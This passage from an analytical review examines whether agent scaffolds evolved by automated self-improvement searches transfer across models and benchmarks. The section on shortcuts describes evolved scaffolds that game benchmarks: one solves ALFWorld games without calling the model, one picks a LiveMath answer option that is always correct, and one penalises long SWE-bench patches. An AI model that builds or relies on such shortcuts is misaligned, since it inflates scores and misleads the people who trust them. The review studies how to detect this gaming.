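Edits like these plausibly help many models, because any model can lose an answer in a long output or delete the wrong file. But the detailed evidence on them comes from the models the searches were meant for. *SelfSearch* counts tool use in its untransferred agents, and AHE's before-and-after cases all come from GPT-5.4. To find out which edits carried over, a team would have to add them to the seed one at a time and run each version on the target model.

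AHE tested its evolved components separately, but only on the source model. Adding the evolved memory alone raised the seed's score from 69.7% to 75.3%. The tools alone raised it to 73.0%, and the middleware, code that runs between the model's steps, to 71.9%. The evolved system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. AHE concludes that "factual harness structure transfers across tasks and models" while strategy written as prose does not. The experiment can't support a conclusion about other models, because it didn't use any. The seed also scored only two tasks lower with the evolved prompt, and the memory, which raised the score most, is itself a list of 12 lessons written in prose.

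The skills study, by contrast, found that general written advice transferred best, though it tested transfer between benchmarks rather than between models. It divides each skill into task-level rules for planning, checking and stopping (Meta), local advice (Experience), instructions for particular tools (Tool) and executable code (Script). With GLM-5.2, Zhao and colleagues moved single components from two benchmarks to the others. The Meta rules raised the score in 9 of 10 cases, by 3.6 points on average. Experience helped in fewer cases, and Tool and Script rarely helped.

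### Workflow edits and model-specific prompts

Weng and colleagues examined the patches that raised the score in their three best SWE-bench agents and found that these mainly changed the workflow and the tools, with little model-specific prompting. They conclude that GEA's improvements are largely "model-agnostic", which suggests that the scaffold would work on many models.

The listed patches fit the description. The best agent gained a tool for extracting code snippets, three revisions of its editing tools, changes to its core logic, and new test logic. The new test logic has the largest listed gain, 22 points.

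The list is limited evidence of how large or general the gains are. All three agents share the same first three patches, which account for 42 points of the listed gains, so the agents provide little more than one independent example. The best agent's listed gains add up to 60 points, but its score rose by 51. The difference could come from omitted patches that lowered the score, or from task sets of different sizes. The list also doesn't date the patches. If the search scored a parent with Haiku and its child with Sonnet, the child's patch would be credited with the improvement from the better model.

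One of the shared patches is named "docutils_debug". Sphinx, one of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, depends on the Docutils library. If the patch does what its name suggests, it may help every model on Sphinx tasks and do little elsewhere, so its gain could carry over to other models but not to other benchmarks.

The inference also has a gap, because a workflow or tool can be as specific to a model as a prompt. The DGM's Polyglot scaffold consists of workflow and tool edits, yet almost none of its gain carried over from o3-mini to the Claude models. The patch tool that helped GPT-OSS-120B in *Reinforcement Building* also addressed one model's weakness. Whether a gain carries over depends on whether the target model has the problem that the edit fixes.

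The measured scores are therefore better evidence for GEA's transfer than the argument about types of edit. Weng and colleagues report a higher score with the best scaffold on every model they tried, on both benchmarks. This rules out the possibility that the scaffold works only with the Claude models used in the search. But the gain could still be much smaller on some models than on others, as the DGM's was.

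### Repeated runs and independent confirmation

AHE's transfer results come from a single ten-round search that took about 32 hours. HarnessCompass and GEA also report transfer for only one final scaffold each. Repeating GEA's search would be expensive, since a full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000. The three results are therefore evidence that these particular scaffolds transfer, but they don't establish how reliably the methods produce scaffolds that do.

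*SelfSearch* transferred four scaffolds from two searches. The two lineages in each search read each other's records and copied each other's tools, so they aren't independent repeats. The paper calls for more work on how consistent the gains are across independent searches. The DeepSeek scaffolds did better than the GPT ones on both solving models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have written better edits, but the prompts are a confound, because DeepSeek's said to give priority to ordinary tasks, while GPT's asked for an agent that was better at improving agents.

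The skills study comes closest to repeating its method, because its exchange covers six benchmarks in each direction. But it ran the evolution only once for each benchmark and model, so luck could still explain an unusual result such as the 11.7-point gain on LiveMathBench. ELITE did repeat some of the searches in its exchange.

All five transfer tests come from the teams that built the methods, and there appears to be no independent replication. These teams choose the target models, the benchmarks and when to publish, and a paper is more appealing if its scaffold transfers. This should lower confidence in the size of the gains more than in their direction. The four studies with listed scores report 22 score changes on transfer, counting each benchmark in the skills study separately, and 21 are positive. If the scaffolds had no effect, about half of the changes would be negative, so the teams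 would have had to leave out roughly 20 negative results.

That calculation treats the results as independent, which they aren't. The AHE gains all come from the same scaffold and tasks, and two *SelfSearch* gains on the same model share one seed score, so if that score was low by chance, both gains are inflated. Teams whose scaffolds fail to transfer might also leave the test out of their papers. Most published tests would then be positive even if no one hid individual scores. The full grid in the skills study, which includes a loss, is harder to explain by such omissions than a single positive transfer.

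Rival teams have partly checked these gains, but only on the source model. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran AHE on their own 50 search tasks, it gained 9.0 points on those tasks but only 3.1 on the other 450. AHE was their baseline, so they had an interest in it looking weak, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no average gain on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks for the evolved scaffolds they tested. An outside team could test transfer most cheaply with *SelfSearch*, whose two searches cost $6.52 and $4.03. Ten new searches with each pair of models would show how much the transfer gain varies between searches, and would cost about $105 in total before benchmark costs.

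## Transfer tests in which the gain disappeared or reversed

Most of the gains in those five tests were positive. *VERSE* moved ten evolved scaffolds to two new solving models, and the average gain was close to zero.

### Ten scaffolds on two new models

VERSE is an add-on for existing search methods that gives the modifying model tools to test a draft edit on a training task before submitting it. In some runs, the modifying model could also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds. The ten scaffolds came from four published methods, each with and without the testing tools, and from two searches with a self-rewriting modifying model. A small model from an unnamed family solved the tasks during the searches, and a mid-size model from the same family wrote the edits.

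The team then froze the scaffolds and ran them on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The test set was 108 Python tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly refreshed benchmark in the style of SWE-bench. No search had used these tasks, and each score is an average over three runs. These are the gains over the seed for eight of the ten scaffolds, in percentage points:

| Search method | Small model, source (seed 28.7) | Qwen3-Coder-480B (seed 13.9) | DeepSeek V3.2 (seed 28.1) |
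|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +1.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Meta-Harness, testing tools | +2.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| AHE | +0.6 | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Self-Harness | +2.5 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
| Self-Harness, testing tools | +4.0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| HarnessX | +2.2 | +2.2 | −3.4 |
| HarnessX, testing tools | +3.7 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| HarnessX, full VERSE | +4.3 | −1.2 | +0.6 |

On DeepSeek, the ten scaffolds averaged 1.6 points below the seed, and only two beat it. On Qwen3-Coder, one scaffold gained 7.1 points, and the other seven in the table gained an average of 0.1 points.

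The source gains were small, though. They average 2.7 points in the table, or about three tasks out of 108, and a single gain of that size could easily be luck. The plain HarnessX scaffold, for example, was the best of three runs, which averaged 28.4%, slightly below the seed. If a scaffold may not have improved results on its own model, its failure on another model is weak evidence about transfer.

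Three separate searches with the full VERSE method raised the small model's score by 3.7 to 4.3 points, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky search, although all three used the same test tasks and seed score. But the scaffold from one of these searches lowered Qwen3-Coder's score by 1.2 points and raised DeepSeek's by only 0.6.

VERSE's largest gain without a model swap was 8.3 points on the same test set, from the best scaffold found in searches with a different solving model, Qwen3.8-27B. The swap test didn't include scaffolds from those searches, so it doesn't show whether larger gains would have transferred better.

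### The scaffold that helped Qwen3-Coder

HarnessX with the testing tools raised Qwen3-Coder from 13.9% to 21.0%, or about eight more tasks. This was the largest of twenty transfer gains, so luck probably contributed, but the logs also show a cause. VERSE compared Qwen3-Coder's runs using the seed with its runs using the transferred scaffold on all 108 tasks.

With the seed, Qwen3-Coder made every edit through the command line, putting the new code in a heredoc, a block of text in a shell command that is closed by a marker line. The shell can treat quotation marks, dollar signs and backticks as its own syntax, so code containing them may be damaged or never arrive. In all eight newly solved tasks, the run with the seed had failed because of this quoting problem before the fix reached the source file.

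The transferred scaffold includes an editor tool that takes the text of an edit as an argument of the tool call, so the shell never interprets it. Qwen3-Coder used this editor in all 108 runs, and its edits reached the files in all eight tasks. The scaffold also reminds the model to edit a file or run the tests if it hasn't done so by certain turns, and it works around two common environment errors, so the editor may not account for the whole gain. Adding only the editor to the seed would measure its share.

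Based on this case, the team proposes that fixes transfer when they address tool-use errors common to many models, but not when they address one model's quirks. This rule is plausible, and the DGM's better file editor fits it too. But DeepSeek gained only 0.9 points with the same scaffold, so even a fix for a common error helps only the models that make it. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because a team can't tell from one model's logs which of its errors are common. The team could instead run the seed on the target model and read the failures, which takes much less compute than a search.

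The team repeated the swap on Terminal-Bench with scaffolds evolved on that benchmark. In that setup the agent sends one shell command per turn and never passes its edits through shell quoting, so there are no quoting errors for a better editor to fix. No scaffold produced a similar jump, and on Qwen3-Coder the ten scaffolds averaged 1.8 points below the seed's 30.0%.

### Two more rounds on the new model

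After testing the frozen scaffolds on SWE-rebench, the team continued the searches for two rounds on each new model. The ten continued searches ended at an average of 17.4% on Qwen3-Coder, 3.5 points above the seed's score on that model, and 26.6% on DeepSeek, 1.4 points below the seed's score there.

*VERSE* reports that the best warm start beat the best cold start on both models, by 22.8% to 17.9% and by 33.0% to 24.4%. This comparison favours warm starts because it takes the best of ten warm starts but the best of only two cold ones. Only the two searches with a self-rewriting modifying model include both kinds. Their scores after two rounds were:

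| Search | Start | Qwen3-Coder (seed 13.9) | DeepSeek (seed 28.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting | warm | 15.4 | 26.2 |
| Self-rewriting | cold | 17.9 | 24.4 |
| Full VERSE | warm | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Full VERSE | cold | 12.7 | 23.2 |

The warm start did better in three of the four pairs, which is weak evidence that the old scaffolds were useful starting points. On DeepSeek, though, all four searches ended with lower scores than the seed.

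A scaffold that scores poorly when frozen can still be a good starting point for adaptation. The plain HarnessX scaffold scored 24.7% on DeepSeek when frozen, 3.4 points below the seed, but reached 33.3% after one round of adaptation. This is a single run, so it shows only that such a recovery can happen.

The cold starts also test whether the modifying model's own procedures carry over, because it keeps the prompts, tools and notes it wrote for itself during the original search. These helped little with the new solving models, since only one of the four cold starts on SWE-rebench ended with a higher score than the seed.

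The procedures did better when the tasks changed and the small solving model stayed the same. In the transfer from SWE-rebench to Terminal-Bench, the two cold starts reached 39.3% and 41.2% after two rounds, compared with 37.1% for the seed. Warm starts with a fixed modifying scaffold reached at most 37.1%. In the transfer from Terminal-Bench to SWE-rebench, the cold starts ended at 27.5% and 30.9%, close to the seed's 28.7%.

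*VERSE* concludes that the optimizer's methods transfer across domains, while the solving scaffold remains specific to its own domain. It lacks a cold-start comparison without the inherited procedures, which would show whether the procedures or the fresh start helped. Full VERSE searches that started from nothing on Terminal-Bench averaged 40.6% within three rounds, so the inherited procedures may have saved about one round.

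### Opposite results from one scaffold

*Reinforcement Building* evolved a scaffold on Muse-Glimmer-30B and tested it on other models using SEC-bench, a set of 200 real vulnerabilities. The scaffold raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. If GPT-OSS-120B's results with this scaffold and with the seed scaffold differed on a quarter of the tasks, the drop is about 3.6 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

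The same scaffold did not improve Muse-Glimmer-30B itself, which scored 87.5% both with the seed and afterwards. With a source gain of zero, the transfer ratio is undefined, and the source result did not predict the scaffold's effect on either target.

Comparing these results with the native gains of 32.2 points changes the modifying model as well, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote those native scaffolds and Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote the transferred one. Fortunately, the paper also reports native scaffolds by Muse-Glimmer-30B:

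| Scaffold | Modifying model | Gain on GPT-OSS-120B | Gain on Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved on Muse-Glimmer-30B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | −12.2 | +24.5 |
| Native | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +3.8 | +26.7 |
| Native | Claude Opus 5.5 | +32.2 | +32.2 |

With the modifying model held fixed, the transferred scaffold gave Gemma 92% of the native gain, compared with three quarters when measured against Claude's scaffold. For GPT-OSS-120B, the transferred scaffold and the best native scaffold are 44 points apart. The difference between the two native scaffolds accounts for 28 of those points, and poor fit accounts for the other 16, which is still a large effect. Each figure comes from one search, so another search could change this split.

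The paper concludes that each model gains most from its own scaffold. It also shows that little of this gain is *self*-improvement, since Gemma-4-31B gained only 6.5 points when it modified its own scaffold.

### Two Gemma models with different weaknesses

With the seed scaffold, the two Gemma models failed in different ways. Gemma-4-31B hit a step or time limit before submitting a patch in 45% of its runs, usually while repeating a command. In one run it printed the same few pieces of source code 133 times in a row and never edited a file. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B stopped early, after a median of 16 steps. It submitted a wrong patch in 60% of its runs and no patch in 32%.

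The search on Gemma-4-31B produced a scaffold that breaks loops. Every command must start with a comment stating the model's latest guess about the flaw. The model may not reread code, and it has about 15 commands to name the cause and choose a fix. A guard interrupts it after three repeated commands, and it can restart up to twice with a note to itself. The share of unfinished runs fell from 45% to 0.5%, and the median run length fell from 102 steps to 29.

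The search on Gemma-4-E4B produced a scaffold that keeps the model working. One tool shows numbered source lines and another replaces them. A third, fixcheck, rebuilds the program and runs the input that triggers the flaw. Rebuilding matters because the model often reran the program without doing so, and its edits seemed to have no effect. The instructions forbid the model to finish until fixcheck reports success. With the new scaffold, the share of runs without a patch fell from 32% to 7%.

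Gemma-4-E4B's scaffold also contains the loop guard. Removing the guard had no measurable effect, while removing all three tools lowered the score by 30.4 points. The guard addresses a problem that this model rarely has. *Reinforcement Building* infers that a scaffold suited to one Gemma model is unlikely to suit the other, which is reasonable, but it doesn't discuss a test that swaps their scaffolds. It does discuss transferring both scaffolds to a third model, Nemotron-3.5, where the larger Gemma's scaffold lowered the score by 3.0 points and the smaller Gemma's left it unchanged.

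### Fitted to the model or to the tasks

A scaffold's gain disappearing on another model doesn't show that the scaffold is overfitted, because overfitting usually means that a gain disappears on new tasks. A test for overfitting would keep the source model and change the tasks.

The Gemma scaffolds pass this test. None of the three evaluation benchmarks includes the training projects, yet Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points on SEC-bench, 30.5 on CyberGym-E2E and 13.0 on PatchBench. Gemma-4-E4B gained 36.1, 12.2 and 10.6 points on the same benchmarks. All six 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The improvements are real for each Gemma model with its scaffold, but neither scaffold helped Nemotron-3.5.

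Other scaffolds fail when the tasks change. *Harmony Harness* (2026) moved evolved scaffolds between two secure-coding benchmarks. The scaffolds produced by Meta-Harness scored below the baseline in both directions, with 39.3 against a baseline of 42.9 on BaxBench and 36.7 against 46.7 on SecRepoBench. The paper's own method stores general and benchmark-specific edits separately and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. Its scaffolds gained 14.2 and 23.3 points on the same two tests.

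The ten scaffolds in *VERSE* lost more performance when moved to a new kind of task than when moved to a new model. On Terminal-Bench instead of SWE-rebench, with the same small solving model, all ten scored below the seed, by 5.1 points on average. With new models on SWE-rebench, their gains mostly disappeared. The original gains were on unseen tasks, so the scaffolds hadn't memorized the training tasks, but they were fitted to repairing issues in code repositories.

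A scaffold may do well on new tasks close to the old ones and badly on distant ones, or the reverse. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for self-evolving agents, measured both. A scaffold that AHE evolved with GPT-5.4 gained 5.5 points on unseen tasks from the same sources but lost 7.5 points on exam questions from other subjects. When a GLM model used that scaffold, its score fell by 7.3 points. A scaffold evolved with DeepSeek raised the GLM model's score by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The same-source test has only 55 tasks, so the differences on it are two to four tasks each, and their signs could change in a repeat.

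A model-specific gain still supports the claim that the agent improved with that model, but not that the improvement will accumulate as developers move to newer models. The DGM's Polyglot scaffold doubled o3-mini's score but barely helped Claude, so its gain may be model-specific.

### Why models prefer different tools

Part of the fit between a model and a scaffold comes from the model's training. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes how Amazon researchers tuned one simple scaffold for several model families. GPT models did worse without their preferred patch format, which agrees with *Reinforcement Building*, where GPT-OSS-120B's patch tool succeeded. Grok-4.20 had trouble with a single tool for viewing and editing, and did better when the researchers split it in two.

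A prompt that helps one model family can also backfire on another. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls helped them stop reasoning and check their assumptions, but Gemini and Grok often took the instruction literally and made empty calls to reach the target. The researchers settled on a shared core, with slightly different prompts and tools for each family. An improvement loop that ran only on Claude could easily keep the 50-call instruction because it works for those models.

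*CoTrace* (2026) found the same dependence after training a model together with its scaffold. It ran three versions of the model in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold from another team, where they solved 34.7%, 24.7% and 36.7% of SWE-bench Lite. The version that solved 24.7% had gone through supervised fine-tuning. In the scaffold developed with it, that version solved 35.0%, and the number of tasks on which it produced no patch fell from 155 to 64. Retraining can therefore change which scaffold suits a model, even when the architecture and developer stay the same.

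### When a newer model makes a component redundant

An upgrade can also remove the weakness that a component was meant to fix. In March 2026, a developer at Anthropic reported that this had happened twice with a scaffold for building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so the scaffold periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so the developer removed the resets.

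With Opus 4.6, the developer also removed the structure that split the work into short sprints. The model then worked on a music program for more than two hours without sprints. A separate evaluator agent had caught bugs throughout the work with Opus 4.5, but with Opus 4.6 it was worth its cost only on harder tasks. The developer kept the planner because the model still built applications with fewer features without it.

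The developer first tried cutting the scaffold drastically, but couldn't match the original's performance or tell which components mattered. Removing components one at a time worked better. The account shows how components can become redundant, but not how often they do, because it relies on the developer's judgement of a few applications rather than on benchmark scores.

Developers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, similarly found that frameworks for guiding earlier models "were now getting in the way" of newer ones. Amazon Science reports that improvements for one model or version often shrink, disappear or turn into losses with newer models. Both accounts introduce simple agent software from Amazon, so the company has a reason to stress the failures of complicated scaffolds.

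*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four elaborate scaffolds for machine-learning engineering with a single long session in a minimal one. Each comparison used the same model, hardware and time limit. With frontier models, none of the four significantly outperformed the minimal scaffold. With the weaker Gemma 4 31B, one of the four had a higher average than the minimal scaffold, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

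Adding components to the minimal scaffold didn't help either. Three parallel agents that could message one another won medals in 33.3% of attempts, compared with 55.7% for a single agent. But the minimal scaffold still let the model read files, edit them and run code, and that access had the largest effect of anything Brilliantov and colleagues tested. People designed these scaffolds, so the result doesn't directly measure what happens to evolved ones. The comparison also covers models of different strength at one time, not successive versions of the same model.

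Differences between scaffolds also seem to have shrunk on SWE-bench. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Although a strong model leaves less room for differences, the gap also narrowed in odds. The best scaffold's odds of success were 2.3 times the worst's with the older model and 1.3 times with the newer ones. The newer range covers only three scaffolds and mixes two models, so the true narrowing may be smaller.

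These results do not show that scaffolds will become unnecessary. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considered whether a capable model could replace specialized scaffolds by working out useful procedures itself. In its tests, the specialized scaffold kept its advantage over a general agent with the same model and task information. The Anthropic developer expects useful scaffolds to change as models improve, because stronger models make harder tasks feasible and those tasks need new support.

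A short-lived gain is less of a problem when it is cheap to replace. In *Reinforcement Building*, the calls to Claude Opus 5.5 for Gemma-4-31B's scaffold cost about $22, not counting the cost of running Gemma on the training and validation tasks. At that price, a team can search for a new scaffold each time it changes models. If a search costs as much as the DGM's $22,000 run on SWE-bench, it makes more sense to test the old scaffold on the new model first, then remove the scaffold's components one at a time.

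## How a positive transfer result can mislead

An evolved scaffold can have a positive transfer gain without being generally better. The seed scaffold may suit the target model badly, or the evolved scaffold may exploit a flaw in the benchmark or use more computation on each task. Benchmark flaws and extra computation help most models, so a scaffold that relies on either can pass a transfer test on every model a team tries.

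### A seed that handicaps the target

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on two target models than on the source model. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps HGM's search but gives the agent more evidence for each edit. The agent can read a single failed attempt, as in HGM, but it can also compare its attempts at two tasks to look for a shared weakness, or compare its attempt at a task with an attempt from another lineage.

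Both searches used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues then ran the frozen scaffolds with two DeepSeek models on the same 60 tasks. Scores are in percent:

| Solving model | Seed | HGM's scaffold | MGM's scaffold | MGM's gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, source | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 | +10.0 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 | +16.7 | 1.67 |
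| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | +30.0 | 3.00 |

MGM's scaffold appears to help V4-Pro three times as much as the model it evolved on, but both V4 models scored surprisingly low with MGM's seed. Liu and colleagues describe V4-Pro as stronger than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, yet it solved 27 tasks with the seed to Qwen's 41. V4-Flash solved 50.0% with MGM's seed, compared with 81.7% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the seed in *SelfSearch* and 64.0% of 50 with ELITE's seed. The task sets differ, but 50.0% is probably well below what V4-Flash can do.

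The likely cause is that the Qwen model ran with thinking enabled, so it could reason at length before each action, while the DeepSeek models ran in non-thinking mode. MGM's scaffold makes up for some of that missing reasoning. Before editing, it traces a path from the failing test to the code that is probably at fault, and if tests still fail after the first repair, it can run more rounds of revision. A model that already thinks before it acts would gain less from these steps.

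This explanation fits the scores, but the seed could also work poorly with the DeepSeek models for some other reason. Rerunning the seed and the evolved scaffold with thinking enabled would test the explanation and take 120 task attempts per model. If the seed then scored 70% on V4-Pro, users could get most of the 30-point gain without the evolved scaffold, simply by enabling thinking.

A smaller problem with the source gain is that the tables list the evolved scaffold's score on Qwen as 78.3%, while an appendix passage gives 61.7%. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, but the transfer ratios depend on which score is correct.

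The weak seed doesn't affect the comparison between MGM and HGM. HGM's scaffold also gained more on the DeepSeek models (10.0 and 25.0 points) than on Qwen (5.0), as we would expect if low seed scores inflate both scaffolds' gains. MGM leads HGM by 5.0, 6.7 and 5.0 points on the three models. Each lead is only three or four tasks and could be due to chance.

A formula in *TransHarness* shows why a weak seed is easy to beat. Suppose the seed solves a fraction p of the tasks. The evolved scaffold rescues a fraction r of the seed's failures and breaks a fraction q of its successes. The gain is then

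(1 − p)r − pq.

If a scaffold rescues 30% of the seed's failures (r = 0.3) and breaks 10% of its successes (q = 0.1), a seed that scores 45% gains 12 points, while one that scores 80% loses 2. The rates are the same in both cases, but the stronger seed has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to break.

*TransHarness* includes a real example with a strong seed scaffold, although it tests transfer to new tasks with the same model. A scaffold evolved with Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on its source tasks. On DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the seed scored 73.2%. The evolved scaffold gained 12.7 points there by solving tasks the seed had failed, but lost 16.8 by failing tasks the seed had solved, for a net loss of 4.1 points.

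The remedy is to run a competent standard scaffold on the target model, alongside the seed and evolved scaffolds. If the standard scaffold scored 72% with V4-Pro, 27 points of the agent's 30-point gain would only bring it up to the usual level, and the other 3 would be an improvement on that level. The DGM's SWE-bench transfer needs the same check because its seed scored only 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

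Even when the model stays the same, a gain can look less impressive once the evolved scaffold is compared with other scaffolds. The largest gain in *TransHarness*, 7.9 points, came from evolving Qwen Code, the Qwen developers' own scaffold, which raised Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score on DeepSWE from 55.8% to 63.7%. But the same model scored 65.5% in the minimal, unevolved mini-swe-agent. *TransHarness* also cites a result from HarnessOpt-Bench, a benchmark of scaffold optimization, in which a simple scaffold still scored lower after evolution than the mature OpenCode scaffold with the same model and tasks.

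Qwen Code's low score also shows that one standard scaffold may not be enough for comparison, because it too may suit the target model badly. Two would be safer, but both have to run under the same conditions as the evolved scaffold, so scores from a public leaderboard can't be used instead.

### Shortcuts that work with any model

A scaffold can raise scores by exploiting a pattern in the benchmark that has little to do with the skill being measured. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, propose a way to measure how much of a gain comes from such shortcuts and how much from extra computation. They add two scaffolds to the usual comparison. One, h₀⁺, is the seed h₀ with as much computation as the evolved scaffold h₁ uses. The other, h₁⁻, is the evolved scaffold with its known shortcuts disabled. For a model m, they split the gain into

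- test-time scaling: T = S(m, h₀⁺) − S(m, h₀)
- overfitting: O = S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₁⁻)
- the remainder: G = S(m, h₁⁻) − S(m, h₀⁺)

The three parts add up to the whole gain, S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₀). An AI agent looks for shortcuts in the evolved code and prompts, and disables each one with the smallest change it can find. A person then reviews the result and how the agent matched the computation. Any shortcut they miss still counts toward G, so O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on general improvement.

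Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of search method, benchmark and model. In 21 of them, the evolved scaffold had a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. Overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and test-time scaling for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. These are the average shares for each benchmark, calculated from the 21 individual results:

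| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text games) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% figure doesn't describe any of these benchmarks well, and it would be wrong to apply it to coding agents. Almost all the gain on SWE-bench Verified remained after the two corrections, but that doesn't show that a gain is general. In two of the five SWE-bench settings, 100% of the gain remained, yet the evolved scaffold scored below the seed on held-out tasks.

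The most extreme case is on ALFWorld, where Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the edits, evolved a scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B. With the seed scaffold, the model had solved none of the 50 search games. The evolved scaffold solved all of them without ever calling the model. Its 503 lines of code include a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes, such as taking an object to the fridge when the task is to cool it.

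This scaffold never calls its model, so S(m, h₁) is the same for every m. Its transfer gain is therefore positive on any model that scores lower than that with the seed, and largest on the models with the lowest seed scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 62% of the search games with its seed, so it would appear to gain 38 points in the scaffold built for the 0.8B model without being called.

Testing on held-out games didn't reveal the problem. The scaffold solved 93.3% of 120 new games, even though 95 of the 120 involved a room or type of task that the search hadn't included. The same objects, appliances and rules appear throughout ALFWorld, and Ding and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.8 already knew the benchmark from its training.

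On LiveMath, the shortcut was an answer option saying that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct every time. All three search methods found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that picks the option before calling the model, while SkillOpt and AHE wrote instructions that favour it. The code would work with any model, and the instructions would work with any model that followed them.

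The same option appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was again correct every time. With Meta-Harness's scaffold, the 0.8B model got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall test score of 60% is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Reporting the two groups of questions separately makes this obvious, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

A coding scaffold can contain a subtler shortcut. One scaffold for SWE-bench Verified warned the model when its patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful fixes in the search had been short. Disabling the warning removed 23% of the gain. The warning would probably help other models on SWE-bench too, but it could discourage them from writing a correct long patch outside that benchmark.

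### Scaffolds fitted to one batch of tasks

Even without an obvious shortcut, a scaffold can fit the tasks used in a transfer test. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Test-Time Harness Evolution, a method that evolves a scaffold during the test itself. The method takes a batch of tasks without the answers. Agents edit three copies of the scaffold over three rounds, guided by logs, error messages and any visible tests. A judge then picks one copy, and that copy's answers to the batch count as the result.

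The main experiments used 50 questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which the model has to turn questions into database queries. In the reference run, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 12% with the seed and 50% with the scaffolds evolved for the five batches of ten questions. Nie and colleagues then gave each batch's scaffold to two other models and ran it on the same ten questions:

| Solving model | Seed | Evolved scaffolds | Gain |
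|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, source | 12.0 | 50.0 | +38.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 32.0 | 56.0 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.0 | 68.0 | +32.0 |

The gains are 12 and 16 more correct answers, so sampling error is unlikely to explain them. The scaffolds also don't seem to be tied to DeepSeek. When MiMo V2.5 ran the whole evolution itself, it scored 52.0%, answering two fewer questions correctly than with DeepSeek's scaffolds.

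The transfer test used different models but the same ten questions. Some of the edits look useful for database work in general, such as checking how the database spells a value before filtering on it. Others may suit BIRD's conventions, such as never rounding unless the question asks for it. The test can't distinguish either kind from edits that happen to fix one of the ten questions.

The choice of questions may also have inflated the gains. Nie and colleagues picked hard questions that the baseline agent had repeatedly missed. This lowers the source model's seed score and leaves unusually many failures for a better scaffold to fix. They acknowledge that the scores don't represent performance on the full benchmark.

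A second experiment provides some evidence against fitting to single questions. Nie and colleagues evolved a scaffold on 30 questions about three databases, froze it, and tested it on 20 questions about four other databases. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10 of the 20 with the evolved scaffold and 2 with the seed scaffold. The evolved changes therefore helped on questions they weren't developed on, at least for DeepSeek and for hard BIRD questions.

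### Changing the tasks and the model together

*TTHE* changes the model in one experiment and the databases in another, but never both at once. A scaffold could pass each test for a different reason and still not help GPT-5.5 on a new database. For example, some edits might correct errors specific to DeepSeek, which would help DeepSeek on new databases, and others might fit only the old questions, which would help GPT-5.5 on those questions.

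The stricter test runs both the seed and the evolved scaffold on the target model with new tasks. For *TTHE*, this would mean testing GPT-5.5 on the four other databases, with the seed and with the frozen scaffold from the 30 questions. Running 20 questions with each scaffold would take only 40 attempts, though a convincing result would need more questions.

The new tasks should come from a different benchmark if possible, because new ALFWorld games and new LiveMath questions contained the old shortcuts. Otherwise, they should at least come from different projects, databases or authors.

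This test should follow the ordinary transfer test, not replace it, because if the gain disappears, as in *Bad Genius*, the cause could be either the new model or the new benchmark. A positive result is easier to interpret because neither the source model's tendencies nor the old benchmark's shortcuts can easily explain it.

Liu and colleagues nearly ran such a test. They froze a scaffold that MGM had evolved with Qwen on 60 Polyglot exercises and ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 225, solving 218 (96.9%). The model and 165 of the exercises were new, but there is no score for V4-Pro with the seed scaffold on the full benchmark, so the transfer gain can't be calculated. The only available comparison is with Qwen, which solved 210 in the same scaffold, and that difference of eight exercises measures the effect of changing the model.

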